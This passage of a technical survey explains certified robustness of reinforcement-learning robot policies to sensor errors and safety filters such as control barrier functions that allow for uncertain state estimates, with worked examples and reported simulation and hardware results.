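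The engineer chooses a definition of success, such as a return above some threshold or a run without a collision. Let p be the probability that the smoothed policy succeeds when the sensors make no errors. Now let the sensors add an error e_t at each step, with a total size of at most B over the run:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert e_t\rVert^2} \le B$$

Kumar and colleagues prove that the probability of success is then still at least

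$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p = 0.99, σ = 0.2 and B = 0.2, the formula gives Φ(2.33 − 1), or about 0.91.

A task with a single sensor reading shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the robot succeeds whenever the added noise is below some limit. For the success rate to be p, the limit must be σΦ⁻¹(p). If a sensor error raises every reading by B, the success rate drops to Φ((σΦ⁻¹(p) − B)/σ), which is the formula above. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other success condition with the same initial success rate can lose more from an error of that size.

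The guarantee needs no assumption about the network's Q-values, and it allows individual actions to change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the video game Pong, where the paddle's movements matter much more when the ball is close and approaching. A method that must certify every action would fail if even one movement changed while the ball was far away.

### Why a run needs more care than an image

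Smoothing began as a defence for image classifiers. The defender adds Gaussian noise once, after the attacker has changed the image, so the attack only moves the centre of the noisy image's distribution. The single-reading argument then applies directly.

In a run, later errors can depend on earlier noise. The noise at the first step affects the robot's action and therefore where it goes, and an attacker who watches the robot can choose the next error accordingly. The noise and errors of the whole run then no longer form a Gaussian with a shifted centre. This can happen even without an attacker, for example if the noise makes the robot turn towards a polished wall and its laser loses a return that it would otherwise have received.

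To deal with this, Kumar and colleagues first show that an attacker gains nothing by choosing errors at random, so they need only consider fixed rules. They then work backwards from the end of the run. Once the history up to some step is fixed, the remaining noise is an ordinary Gaussian, which is the same in every direction, so only the size of the remaining errors matters. They can therefore replace two successive errors of sizes 3 and 4 with one error of size 5 at the earlier step. Repeating this moves the whole budget B to the first reading, where the single-reading argument applies.

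The bound is the best possible for a theorem that covers every task and policy, because some tasks depend on a single reading. For most robots it will be pessimistic. When Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed policies, they performed much better than the certificate guaranteed, though this may be partly because smoothed policies are hard to attack well.

The exact value of p is unknown, so it was estimated from 10,000 simulated runs with 95% confidence. In the cart-and-pole task and a single round of Pong (about 100 steps), the smoothed policy's certified average return was higher than the return an undefended policy actually achieved under attack. The certificates did not extend well to full games.

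### How ordinary noise uses up the budget

The poor result for long games follows from the definition of B. If each of d sensor channels has a typical error of s at each of H steps, the total is about s√(dH), which grows as the run continues.

The cart and pole task has four sensor channels and lasts 200 steps. With p still 0.99 and σ still 0.2, a sensor error of 0.02 in every channel at every step is a tenth of the smoothing noise, but its total size is 0.02 × √800 ≈ 0.57. The guaranteed success rate falls to Φ(2.33 − 2.83), or about 0.31.

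| Sensor error | Total size | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in one reading of one channel | 0.20 | 91% |
| 0.02 in one channel for 200 steps | 0.28 | 82% |
| 0.02 in four channels for 200 steps | 0.57 | 31% |
| 3 in one reading, as when a laser misses a wall | 3.00 | Practically 0% |

More testing helps only a little. If the smoothed policy succeeded in all 10,000 simulated runs, the engineer could claim p ≥ 0.9997 with 95% confidence, and the guarantee in the third row would rise to about 73%. Increasing σ raises the guarantee for the same budget and p, but the policy then has to work with noisier observations. With σ = 0.6, the guarantee would be 92% if p stayed at 0.99 and only 46% if p fell to 0.8. Even a σ of 0.2 typically moves the pole's reported angle by 11 degrees in this task.

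The 31% is a poor forecast of the success rate under random sensor noise. Independent Gaussian noise of 0.02 combines with the smoothing noise of 0.2 to give noise of √(0.2² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.201, and a policy that succeeds 99% of the time at 0.200 will do almost equally well at 0.201. The certified figure is lower because it has to cover the most harmful sequence of errors with the same total size. An engineer who knows the random part of the sensor noise should therefore include it in the simulation when estimating p, and keep the budget B for errors that the simulation leaves out, such as an unknown bias.

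### CROP and the choice of what to certify

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, developed certificates for single actions as well as for whole runs. For single actions, they average the network's Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and take the action with the highest average. If Q-values lie between 0 and 1, and the best two averages are q₁ and q₂, no error smaller than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right]$$

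can change the action. For averages of 0.8 and 0.6 and σ = 0.2, r is about 0.06. A larger σ increases the factor in front but usually brings the two averages closer together, so the best σ depends on the task. Most methods did best in Pong with σ between 0.01 and 0.03, while some in the road-crossing game Freeway kept improving up to 1.0.

Wu and colleagues give three bounds for whole runs. One limits the loss in average return, using only the highest and lowest possible returns. It is very loose. If a smoothed policy averages 198 out of a possible 200 on the cart and pole, then with σ = 0.2 and a total error of 0.2, this bound guarantees an average return of only about 38.

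Another bound guarantees a minimum median return when each step's error is at most ε, using the return at percentile Φ(−ε√H/σ) of the error-free runs. In the example with four noisy channels, that is the 0.23rd percentile, or roughly the 23rd-worst of 10,000 runs.

The remaining method uses the action certificates to list every action that a permitted error could cause, then follows every resulting path through the simulator and records the lowest return. This gives much tighter bounds, but the simulator must be deterministic and the number of paths grows quickly. In Freeway, the lowest return often matched the return under an actual attack. In Pong, the search gave useful guarantees only for small errors.

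Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods, including CARRL. In Freeway, training with Gaussian noise gave certificates hardly better than those from ordinary training, and increasing σ did not help. Methods that penalised sensitivity to worst-case errors did much better. Adding noise during training may therefore not be enough to make a policy easy to certify.

### CAMP

Certified-rAdius-Maximizing Policy (CAMP) training is designed to give the smoothed policy a better certificate. An error is less likely to change an action if the best Q-value is far above the second-best, so Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, train the policy to widen this gap.

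Widening it directly during Q-learning makes the Q-values too high and the training unstable, so CAMP uses two networks. A reference network learns Q-values in the usual way from noisy observations. The primary network, which the robot will use, learns to prefer the same actions as the reference network, with an added penalty for small gaps. The total loss is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{Q}} + \ell_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda \max\{0,\; \eta - [Q(o,a_1)-Q(o,a_2)]\}$$

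The first term is the reference network's Q-learning error. The second measures how much the two networks' action preferences differ. In the third, a₁ and a₂ are the primary network's best and second-best actions for the noisy observation o, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the gap between the two actions' Q-values is 0.2 and the target η is 0.5, the penalty is 0.3λ. Widening the gap in favour of a bad action would do harm, so the reference network provides a check that a₁ is better than a₂. Wang and colleagues set η to the full range of Q-values in the current training batch, so the penalty always favours a wider gap.

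The loss is used only in training, and the certificate comes afterwards from policy smoothing, with 10,000 simulated runs per setting, so it remains valid even if the reasoning behind the loss is imperfect. For the cart and pole, where the reward is 1 for each step the pole stays up, Wang and colleagues certify the probability of reaching each step and add the results. If that probability were 0.99 at all 200 steps with σ = 0.2, the certified average return would be 181 for a total error of 0.2 and 62 for a total error of 0.57.

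They compared CAMP with ordinary Gaussian noise training at the same σ.

| Task | What the policy observes | CAMP's certified return |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Four numbers, from one step or the last five | Higher at every noise level tested |
| Highway driving | Motion of nearby cars | Much higher at every noise level tested |
| Freeway, one-round Pong, Bank Heist | Grey images of 84 × 84 pixels | Slightly higher |

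The largest gain came on the cart and pole with five steps of observations, where CAMP at σ = 0.4 doubled the certified return for total errors between 0.2 and 1.0. CAMP also did better under actual attacks in most settings. On the highway, attacks with a total size of 0.4 or more greatly reduced the return of every policy trained the ordinary way, but did not affect CAMP policies trained with noise.

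Training with CAMP took about twice as long in most tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained without observation noise, CAMP scored 195.8 on the five-step cart and pole, compared with 199.5 for the ordinary method, and did equally well or slightly better in the other tasks they report. CAMP did not eliminate near-ties between actions. Over 10,000 runs of the cart and pole, the smallest gap between the best two Q-values was never more than about 0.0002. A tiny error could still change the action in such a state, so the improvement must come mostly from other states.

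Like CARRL, CAMP works only when the policy chooses from a list of actions, a restriction that policy smoothing itself does not have. Wang and colleagues also note that certified returns remain well below what the same policies achieve without noise, and quickly fall to zero as the permitted error grows.

A later method makes the policy more cautious about variable returns. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, replace the average return with

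$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta\,\cdot\,\text{return}}\big] \approx \text{mean} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{variance}$$

where a negative β penalises variance. With β = −0.1, for example, a Gaussian return with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 is worth 95. In simulated moon landing, pole balancing and machine maintenance, moderately cautious training generally raised the certified return, even when the certificate concerned the ordinary average. In the moon-landing task, the certificates improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and got worse at −0.8.

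The maintenance task suggests why, since a cautious policy repairs the machine earlier and so still orders a necessary repair when the sensor slightly understates the wear. A policy that is too cautious wastes money on repairs. To make the calculation manageable, Li and colleagues assume that only the first observation contains an error. Kumar and colleagues proved that this case gives a valid bound for their own guarantee, but it is an assumption in Li and colleagues' work.

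### Penalising changes in the action

Smoothing makes a policy less sensitive by adding noise to its input. Training can also penalise sensitivity directly. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the state-adversarial decision process in 2020, add a penalty for the largest change in action that any permitted error could cause. For a policy that outputs continuous commands μ(s), the penalty is essentially

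$$\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \lVert \mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\rVert^2$$

with each command scaled by the randomness of the policy's actions. B(s) is the perturbation set around the state s. For a Q-network, the penalty instead applies when an error could make another action look better than the current best.

Finding the worst error for every training state is difficult. One option is to search for it with gradient steps, adding some randomness because the gradient is zero at the true state, but this search may miss the worst error. The other option is to compute an upper limit on the change in the policy's output, using bounds like CARRL's. Training then reduces this limit, which the engineer can also use as a certificate after training.

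The table gives average scores over 50 runs on three simulated walking robots, for the version that uses computed bounds. The random errors and the attacks had the same maximum size per input.

| Robot and training | No error | Random errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper, with penalty | 3,704 | 3,709 | 1,224 |
| Walker, ordinary | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
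| Walker, with penalty | 4,487 | 4,475 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid, ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid, with penalty | 6,401 | 6,208 | 4,690 |

The penalty greatly improved scores under attack and lowered them little or not at all when there was no attack. Random errors barely affected even the policies with ordinary training, so the penalty would help a robot whose sensor noise resembles those errors much less than the last column suggests. A simpler approach, training on attacked observations without the penalty, failed badly. The hopper trained that way for half its steps scored only 174 without any errors.

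In four video games, Zhang and colleagues also counted the steps at which no error of 1/255 in pixel brightness could change the action. With the penalty and computed bounds, they certified every step in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in Bank Heist and 47.5% in Road Runner. If no action can change, the return cannot change either, so the Pong certificate covers the whole game. This argument fails for Bank Heist and Road Runner, because a single different action may lead to states that nobody has checked. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a certified return was impossible for most tasks. Policy smoothing later provided one, though its guarantee is about probabilities.

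A policy without a certificate may still be robust. A Pong policy trained with the search instead of the computed bounds kept a perfect score under attack, although Zhang and colleagues could not certify any of its actions.

### Limits on the action and the robot's path

A *Lipschitz-bounded* policy has a limit on its sensitivity everywhere. If its constant is L, then for any two observations

$$\lVert \pi(o)-\pi(o')\rVert \le L\,\lVert o-o'\rVert$$

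If a policy network has Lipschitz constant L, an observation error of size ε can change the action by at most Lε. One way to bound L is to limit how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. ReLU units never increase a difference, so three layers that each stretch it by a factor of at most 2 give a Lipschitz constant of at most 8. This bound holds for all inputs but is often loose, and a very small L may prevent the policy from learning sharp reactions it needs.

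According to Wu and colleagues, averaging Q-values that lie between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ also gives a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.8/σ. With σ = 0.2, an observation error of 0.02 can change an averaged Q-value by no more than 0.08.

A limit on the action does not limit the robot's path, because each wrong action changes the next state. In the corridor example, the policy's Lipschitz constant is the gain K, and the formula derived earlier gives the robot's worst distance from the centre for sensor errors up to ε.

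| Gain K | Largest change in one command | Worst distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2ε | 1.2ε |
| 0.37 | 0.37ε | 2.2ε |
| 0.25 | 0.25ε | 5ε |
| 0.21 | 0.21ε | 21ε |
| 0.15 | 0.15ε | No limit |

The least sensitive policy is the most dangerous because it corrects too weakly to keep the robot in the corridor, even with a perfect sensor. To bound the robot's deviation, an engineer also needs to know how the closed loop responds to a wrong command. If the loop shrinks every deviation to at most a fraction ρ of its size at each step, and a wrong command moves the robot by at most Lε, then a deviation that starts within Lε/(1 − ρ) stays within it. Finding ρ requires a model of the robot's motion, which training with a sensitivity penalty does not provide.

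### From the simulator to a robot

Kumar, Wu, Wang, Li, Zhang and their colleagues all tested their methods only in simulation. Zhang and colleagues expected their penalty to help with sensing errors on real robots, such as hands that manipulate objects, but did not test this. A smoothing certificate calculated from simulated runs holds only in the simulator, as does the statistical certificate of Curcio and colleagues.

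The certificate also applies only to the policy with the added noise. The policies in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* are deployed without smoothing, so the certificates serve only as a check on how smoothly the trained policies behave.

The theorem behind policy smoothing holds for any process in which the robot adds the noise itself, so an engineer could estimate p from trials on the physical robot instead of in a simulator. If 299 independent trials with σ = 0.2 all succeeded, p would be at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. That estimate would already account for the real motors and the sensor errors present during the trials, so B would have to cover only new errors.

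The new errors would still have to be small. If the policy reads positions in metres, with B = 0.2 and 200 steps per run, the 91% guarantee would cover a camera knocked 1.4 cm out of place along one axis. The robot would also have to complete all 299 trials with a typical error of 20 cm deliberately added to each coordinate.

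## Safety filters that allow for errors in the state estimate

Limiting a policy's sensitivity does not by itself keep a robot safe. A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes against a model of the robot's motion. If the model predicts that the robot can stay within a chosen set of safe states, the filter passes the action unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest acceptable action. The filter works with clean-trained or noise-trained policies, without retraining them. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) reports that engineers use such filters during training, when a policy tries out risky actions, and after the policy moves to a robot. However, the filter has to know where the robot is, and it relies on the same imperfect sensors as the policy.

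### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Let ḣ(x, u) be the rate at which h changes in state x under command u. The function h is a *control barrier function* if some command always satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\kappa\, h(x)$$

where κ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. (The theory also allows other increasing functions of h on the right.) Far inside the safe set, h is large and the robot may approach the boundary quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and the robot may go no further. If the condition holds at all times, h never falls below h(0)e^(−κt), which is always positive. Requiring h never to fall would also be safe, but Guerrier and colleagues note that this is too restrictive, since the robot could never move closer to the boundary.

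At each step, the filter finds the command closest to the policy's:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge -\kappa\,h(x)$$

For robots whose motion depends linearly on the command, a computer can solve this problem in real time.

### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall and must stay at least 0.2 metres away. Let d be its distance from the wall and v its speed towards the wall, which the policy sets directly. Then h = d − 0.2 and ḣ = −v. With κ = 1 per second, the condition is v ≤ d − 0.2. The robot may drive at up to 1.8 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, and it slows to a stop as it nears 0.2 metres.

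Now suppose the measured distance can be wrong by up to 0.3 metres. If the sensor overstates the distance by that much, it reads 0.3 metres when the robot touches the wall, and the filter still permits 0.1 metres per second. The robot hits the wall even though every command satisfied the condition for the measured distance. The safety proof requires the condition to hold for the true distance.

To restore the guarantee, the filter can apply the condition to the shortest distance that fits the reading. For a reading d̂, that distance is d̂ − 0.3, so the speed limit becomes v ≤ d̂ − 0.5.

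| Reading | True distance | Limit without a margin | Limit with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.7 to 2.3 m | 1.8 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.7 to 1.3 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.2 to 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | Stop |
| 0.2 m | Contact to 0.5 m | Stop | Reverse at 0.3 m/s |

With the margin, the robot stops at a reading of 0.5 metres, when its true clearance is between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. In the worst case, it keeps exactly the required 0.2 metres. If the sensor understates the distance by 0.3 metres, the robot stops 0.6 metres too early. A larger κ would let the robot approach faster but would not change where it stops. The guarantee holds even if the error varies over time, as long as it stays within 0.3 metres.

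### The measurement-robust condition

For most robots, it is harder to find the worst state that fits the estimate. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, avoid the search by using Lipschitz constants. They split the change in h into two parts:

$$\dot h(x,u) = F(x) + G(x)\cdot u$$

F is the change that would happen without any command, and G is the effect of the command. Safety requires F(x) + G(x)·u + κh(x) ≥ 0 at the true state x. The filter has only an estimate x̂ that lies within ε of x. Let L_F, L_G and L_h be the Lipschitz constants of F, G and h. Moving from x̂ to x then changes F by at most L_F ε, κh by at most κL_h ε, and G·u by at most L_G ε‖u‖. The filter requires enough in reserve to cover all three changes:

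$$F(\hat x)+G(\hat x)\cdot u+\kappa h(\hat x)\;\ge\;\varepsilon\,\big(L_F+\kappa L_h+L_G\lVert u\rVert\big)$$

Any command that satisfies this *measurement-robust* condition at the estimate also satisfies the ordinary condition at the true state. For the robot and the wall, F is zero, G is −1 everywhere and L_h is 1. The required reserve is therefore 0.3, which gives v ≤ d̂ − 0.5 again.

The last term grows with the size of the command, because an error in the state can change what a command does. Suppose the robot seems to be driving parallel to the wall, but its heading may be off by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). It could then be approaching the wall at up to a tenth of its speed, so the filter requires 0.1v ≤ d̂ − 0.5. At a reading of 0.6 metres, this limits the speed to 1 metre per second, whereas there would be no limit if the heading were known exactly.

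If the motors had unlimited strength, a suitable command would exist whenever

$$\varepsilon < \max\left\{\frac{\lVert G(\hat x)\rVert}{L_G},\; \frac{F(\hat x)+\kappa h(\hat x)}{L_F+\kappa L_h}\right\}$$

If the error in the state estimate is below the first limit, it is too small to reverse the effect of a command, so a strong enough command will keep the robot safe. If the error is below the second limit, the robot is safe without any command.

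Dean and colleagues use these limits to plan the training of a camera-based estimator. In their error model, part of the estimator's error at a given state is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images from nearby states. Halving that part takes four times as many images, so engineers should collect most images where the tolerable error is smallest.

They tested the condition on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. An estimator trained on 800 images supplied its position and tilt. The Segway left the safe range of tilt and rotation speed with an ordinary filter, but stayed inside it with the robust filter, which assumed an error of at most ε = 0.2. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above that limit.

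### Trials on a real Segway

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) describes the first hardware trials of the method, in which a Segway had to stay behind a line 2 metres from the origin. Unlike the robot in the wall example, a Segway cannot change speed instantly. It brakes by leaning back, and to do that it must first roll further forward. So a Segway that is just behind the line and moving towards it at full speed will cross it whatever the filter does.

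The filter therefore plans ahead with a *backup controller* that brings the Segway upright. At each step, it simulates one second of the Segway's motion under this controller. The barrier functions measure how far this motion stays from the line and indicate whether it ends in a state from which the controller can keep the Segway balanced.

A stereo camera supplied the position estimate, and wheel sensors and a motion sensor supplied the speed and tilt. Cosner and colleagues compared the camera's estimates with motion capture and set ε to 0.4 metres. They drove the Segway towards the line at 1 metre per second. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both positions stayed behind the line. The filter ran 250 times a second on the Segway's own computer.

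The trial confirms on a physical robot that camera error can make the ordinary guarantee fail and that a margin can prevent the failure. Cosner and colleagues show only one run with each filter, which is weak evidence about how often the margin works. They also estimated some of the Lipschitz constants by sampling states in simulation and taking the steepest slope they found. If the sampling missed a steeper slope, the margin would be too small. The theorem would apply equally to a neural network's commands, but a hand-designed controller proposed the commands in the trial, so it did not test how well a learned policy works when a filter keeps overriding it.

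### A margin that does not depend on the error bound

An error in the estimate does harm only by changing the command. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, use this fact to build a filter without choosing ε. Their *robust control barrier function* requires

$$F(\hat x)+G(\hat x)\cdot u+\kappa h(\hat x)\;\ge\;\gamma_1\lVert G(\hat x)\rVert+\gamma_2\lVert G(\hat x)\rVert^2$$

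where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive numbers that the engineer tunes. Suppose the estimation error changes the filter's command by at most c. The wrong command can then lower ḣ by at most c‖G‖. If c is no larger than γ₁, the first term on the right covers the loss, and the robot stays in the original safe set. If c is larger, the uncovered loss is at most (c − γ₁)‖G‖ − γ₂‖G‖². This expression is never greater than (c − γ₁)²/(4γ₂), so the robot may leave the safe set, but only as far as

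$$h \ge -\frac{(c-\gamma_1)^2}{4\gamma_2\,\kappa}$$

In the wall example, ‖G‖ is 1 and a distance error of 0.3 metres changes the speed limit by 0.3 metres per second, so c = 0.3. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.1, the robot stops at a reading of 0.4 metres, where its true clearance may be only 0.1 metres. The formula gives the same result: h can fall to −0.2²/0.4 = −0.1, which is 0.1 metres below the required clearance. The engineer can build the filter without knowing the size of the error, but must know it to work out how close the robot may come to the wall.

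Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ usually allow larger errors, but only up to a point, because very large values make the filter's command change sharply with small changes in the estimate, which increases c. They can also make the robot too cautious. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor with errors that made it seem further from the walls than it was. An ordinary filter failed with errors as small as 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and the same error, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor instead of following its planned path.

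The measurement-robust condition has no comparable guarantee for errors larger than ε. In a one-dimensional simulation that began slightly outside the safe set, a controller based on this condition let the state grow without limit once the error was large enough, while the new filter kept it bounded. If the robot has an ordinary barrier function and no limits on its commands, the new filter can always find a suitable command. Real motors have limits, so engineers still have to check that a suitable command exists.

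### Four settings of the margin on a tracked robot

In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) tested this type of filter on a tracked robot that drove past two round obstacles on a raised concrete platform. The robot estimated its position by *visual-inertial odometry*, which combines features tracked in camera images with readings from a motion sensor. Without an outside position fix, such an estimate becomes more uncertain as the robot drives.

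One version of the filter had no margin, and another used fixed values of γ₁ and γ₂. In the "tunable" version, the values shrank as the robot's estimated position moved away from the boundary. For example, γ₁ fell by 63% when h rose from 0 to 0.5.

Daş and colleagues' own version chose new values of γ₁ and γ₂ at every step. It took a 95% uncertainty range from the odometry software, sampled 100 possible states from it, and calculated how much the filter's command would vary between them. It then searched a grid of values for the pair that would let the robot stray least from the safe set. This took about 13 of the 20 milliseconds available per step.

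The table shows whether the robot stayed safe and, if it did, a measure of how long it deviated from its planned path. The simulated position errors were at most 5 cm in one direction and 10 cm in the other.

| Margin | Simulation with errors | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | Fell off the platform after 24 s |
| Fixed | Safe, 30.5 s | Safe, 35.8 s |
| Tunable | Safe, 25.3 s | Violated the safety limit |
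| Chosen at every step | Safe, 26.9 s | Safe, 16.6 s |

By this measure, the tunable margin was the best of the three in simulation, but it was unsafe on the robot. Daş and colleagues attribute the failure to uncertainty that changed over time, since the margin depended on the estimated position but not on how uncertain that estimate was. An error that makes an edge look farther away also shrinks the margin just when the robot needs it. The simulated errors had a fixed limit and did not reveal the problem.

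The successful version's guarantee also has gaps. The 100 samples may miss the state that would change the command most. The 95% range applies to a single moment rather than a whole run, and the robot makes 50 decisions a second. The range also comes from the odometry software's model of its errors, which may be wrong. Daş and colleagues report one time for each setting and no failure rates, so the trial supports adapting the margin to the uncertainty but doesn't establish how reliable the result is.

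### Error bounds from calibration data

A bound based on the largest error in a few trials has no stated probability of holding in the next run. *Conformal prediction* derives one from recorded data without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, apply it to whole runs:

1. Record M runs with both the robot's estimates and its true states.
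2. Find the largest estimation error in each run, which is the run's *score*.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. For a desired probability p, use the score in position k = ⌈(M + 1)p⌉ as the error bound, where the brackets mean rounding up.

If the new run happens under the same conditions as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all M + 1 runs, so the chance that its score is no larger than the chosen one is at least p. The formal requirement is *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the runs would not change their joint probability. Successive errors within a run may depend on each other in any way.

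The bound covers every recorded step of a run, whereas setting ε to two standard deviations covers most readings but few whole runs. A 95% bound needs at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 it equals the largest score. The 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 19 runs, the bound has a 13.5% chance (0.9^19) of covering fewer than 90% of future runs, and using more runs reduces that chance.

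Jahanshahi and Chen used 500 simulated runs of a robot passing between round obstacles with a radius of 2. Position readings were off by up to 0.1 along each axis. The 476th-smallest score gave a 95% error bound of 0.0742. Their filter enlarges the obstacles by this amount plus a small allowance for growth in the error between samples. It also calculates the worst case for how the robot and its estimate could move over the next five seconds. If all the assumptions hold, the robot avoids the obstacles for the whole run with at least 95% probability. In the simulations it avoided them more than 95% of the time, which Jahanshahi and Chen attribute to the worst-case parts of the calculation.

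This guarantee concerns the closed loop, unlike a certificate for a network's output. Applying it to a physical robot requires calibration runs with that robot's sensors and a separate system, such as motion capture, to record the true states. Engineers can also use conformal bounds in proofs completed before the robot runs.

The filter can invalidate the calibration. Changing the margin changes the robot's routes, and its sensors may make different errors along the new ones. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore record the runs with the filter switched on and repeat the calibration until the bound stops changing. In their example, these steps made no difference because the commands did not affect the estimation error.

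A 95% guarantee can be correct and still give a robot no protection in some conditions. If 5% of runs take place in fog, for example, the bound can fail in every one of them and still hold in 95% of runs overall.

### Conformal shields

When a policy chooses from a list of actions, a filter can work as a *shield*, which specifies the permitted actions in each state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines a shield with conformal prediction for an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A network classifies each camera image into one of 15 states, which are the combinations of five sideways positions and three headings. Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every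 state in the set. If one possible state permits going straight or left and another permits going straight or right, the aircraft must go straight.

Scarbro and colleagues tested probabilities of 95%, 99% and 99.5% with images from a simulated robot that stood in for the aircraft. The conformal shield generally reduced the chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far, compared with an ordinary shield that relies on the network's single estimate. Higher probabilities gave larger sets of states and fewer failures, but the aircraft more often got stuck because it had no permitted action. At 95% it rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with the ordinary shield, but at 99% and 99.5% it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

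There is no proof that the aircraft stays safe with this shield. The calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, but an aircraft under the shield's control visits a different mix of positions. The chosen probability also applies to a single image rather than a whole run.

Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of failure when perception is perfect. The shield permits an action only if its estimated risk of later failure, assuming the best possible choices afterwards, is at most λ. If the aircraft starts safely and never gets stuck, its chance of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n. For λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is 96%, so even with perfect perception it guarantees only a 4% chance of avoiding failure.

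### When the camera or laser meets something unfamiliar

A network that estimates the state can make much larger errors on scenes unlike its training data. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) measured how this affects a barrier filter without a margin. In simulation, a small racing car located obstacles with a laser scanner and a network trained on small round obstacles. The car never hit a round obstacle, but it collided in 18% of 1,000 runs where the obstacles were much larger squares, triangles and stars. A simulated four-legged robot with a camera collided in 2% of runs in familiar scenes and in 97% of runs with a cube in fog.

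Yun and Azizan multiply the measurement-robust margin by a score of how unfamiliar the input is. The score can come from training several networks and measuring how much their outputs differ, or from SCOD, which compares the network's sensitivity to the new input with its sensitivity to the training data. Calibration removes inputs with unusual scores from the familiar data, then finds the largest ratio of actual error to score among the rest.

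With either score, neither robot collided in the unfamiliar scenes. The car got stuck in 66% of runs with the several-network score and in 4% with SCOD. The four-legged robot had no destination, so its result does not show whether it could still do useful work.

The margin with SCOD covered the car's error in distance only 21% of the time and its error in angle 54% of the time, yet the car avoided every collision. The theorem requires the error to stay within the margin, so it does not explain the car's safety in these tests. Yun and Azizan accordingly describe their safety assurances as empirical. The method depends on the score rising when the network is wrong, so a network that is confidently wrong would get a small margin. Yun and Azizan compared the method only with a filter that had no margin, so a large fixed margin might have worked as well.

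### When no safe action remains

Sometimes no command satisfies a filter's condition. For example, a robot small enough to treat as a point might have to stay 0.2 metres from the walls on both sides of a passage. If its position is known exactly, it can pass through a gap 0.4 metres wide. If the position estimate can be off by up to 0.3 metres, the filter must keep the estimate 0.5 metres from each wall, which is impossible in a gap narrower than 1 metre. The robot may be safe in the middle of such a gap, but the filter cannot confirm it.

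A backup controller reduces this problem when the state is known exactly, because the filter approves only actions from which the backup can take over. It does not solve the problem when the state is uncertain. The theorem of Cosner and colleagues assumes that every safe state has a command satisfying the robust conditions, and they left to later work how to ensure this for general robots.

The usual practical answer is a *slack variable*, which lets the filter violate its condition but imposes a large penalty for doing so. The computer then always returns a command that violates the condition as little as possible. Dean and colleagues note that a small violation may have a limited effect on safety, but the original guarantee no longer applies. In Jahanshahi and Chen's method, any positive slack removes the 95% guarantee. An engineer who reports such a guarantee therefore also has to report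 how often the filter used the slack.

The other option is to stop the task and hand control to a fallback. Scarbro and colleagues suggest halting, taking another reading or alerting a human operator when the shield permits no action. An aircraft on a taxiway can halt safely, but a Segway has to keep moving its wheels to stay upright, so its fallback needs a working controller and a good enough estimate of its tilt.

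## Formally verified controllers tested on a real car

Besides filtering a robot's actions as it runs, engineers can check its policy before deployment by computing every state the robot could reach while following it. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) did this in *Case Study* for twelve neural networks that steer a small racing car, then drove the real car 20 times with each network. These 240 runs directly test whether a certificate for a simulated closed loop holds on a physical robot.

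### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* begins with a set of possible starting states, computes a set that contains every possible state one step later, and repeats this until the end of the run. If no set includes an unsafe state, no run that follows the model can fail. Ordinary simulation tries one starting state at a time and may miss one that leads to failure.

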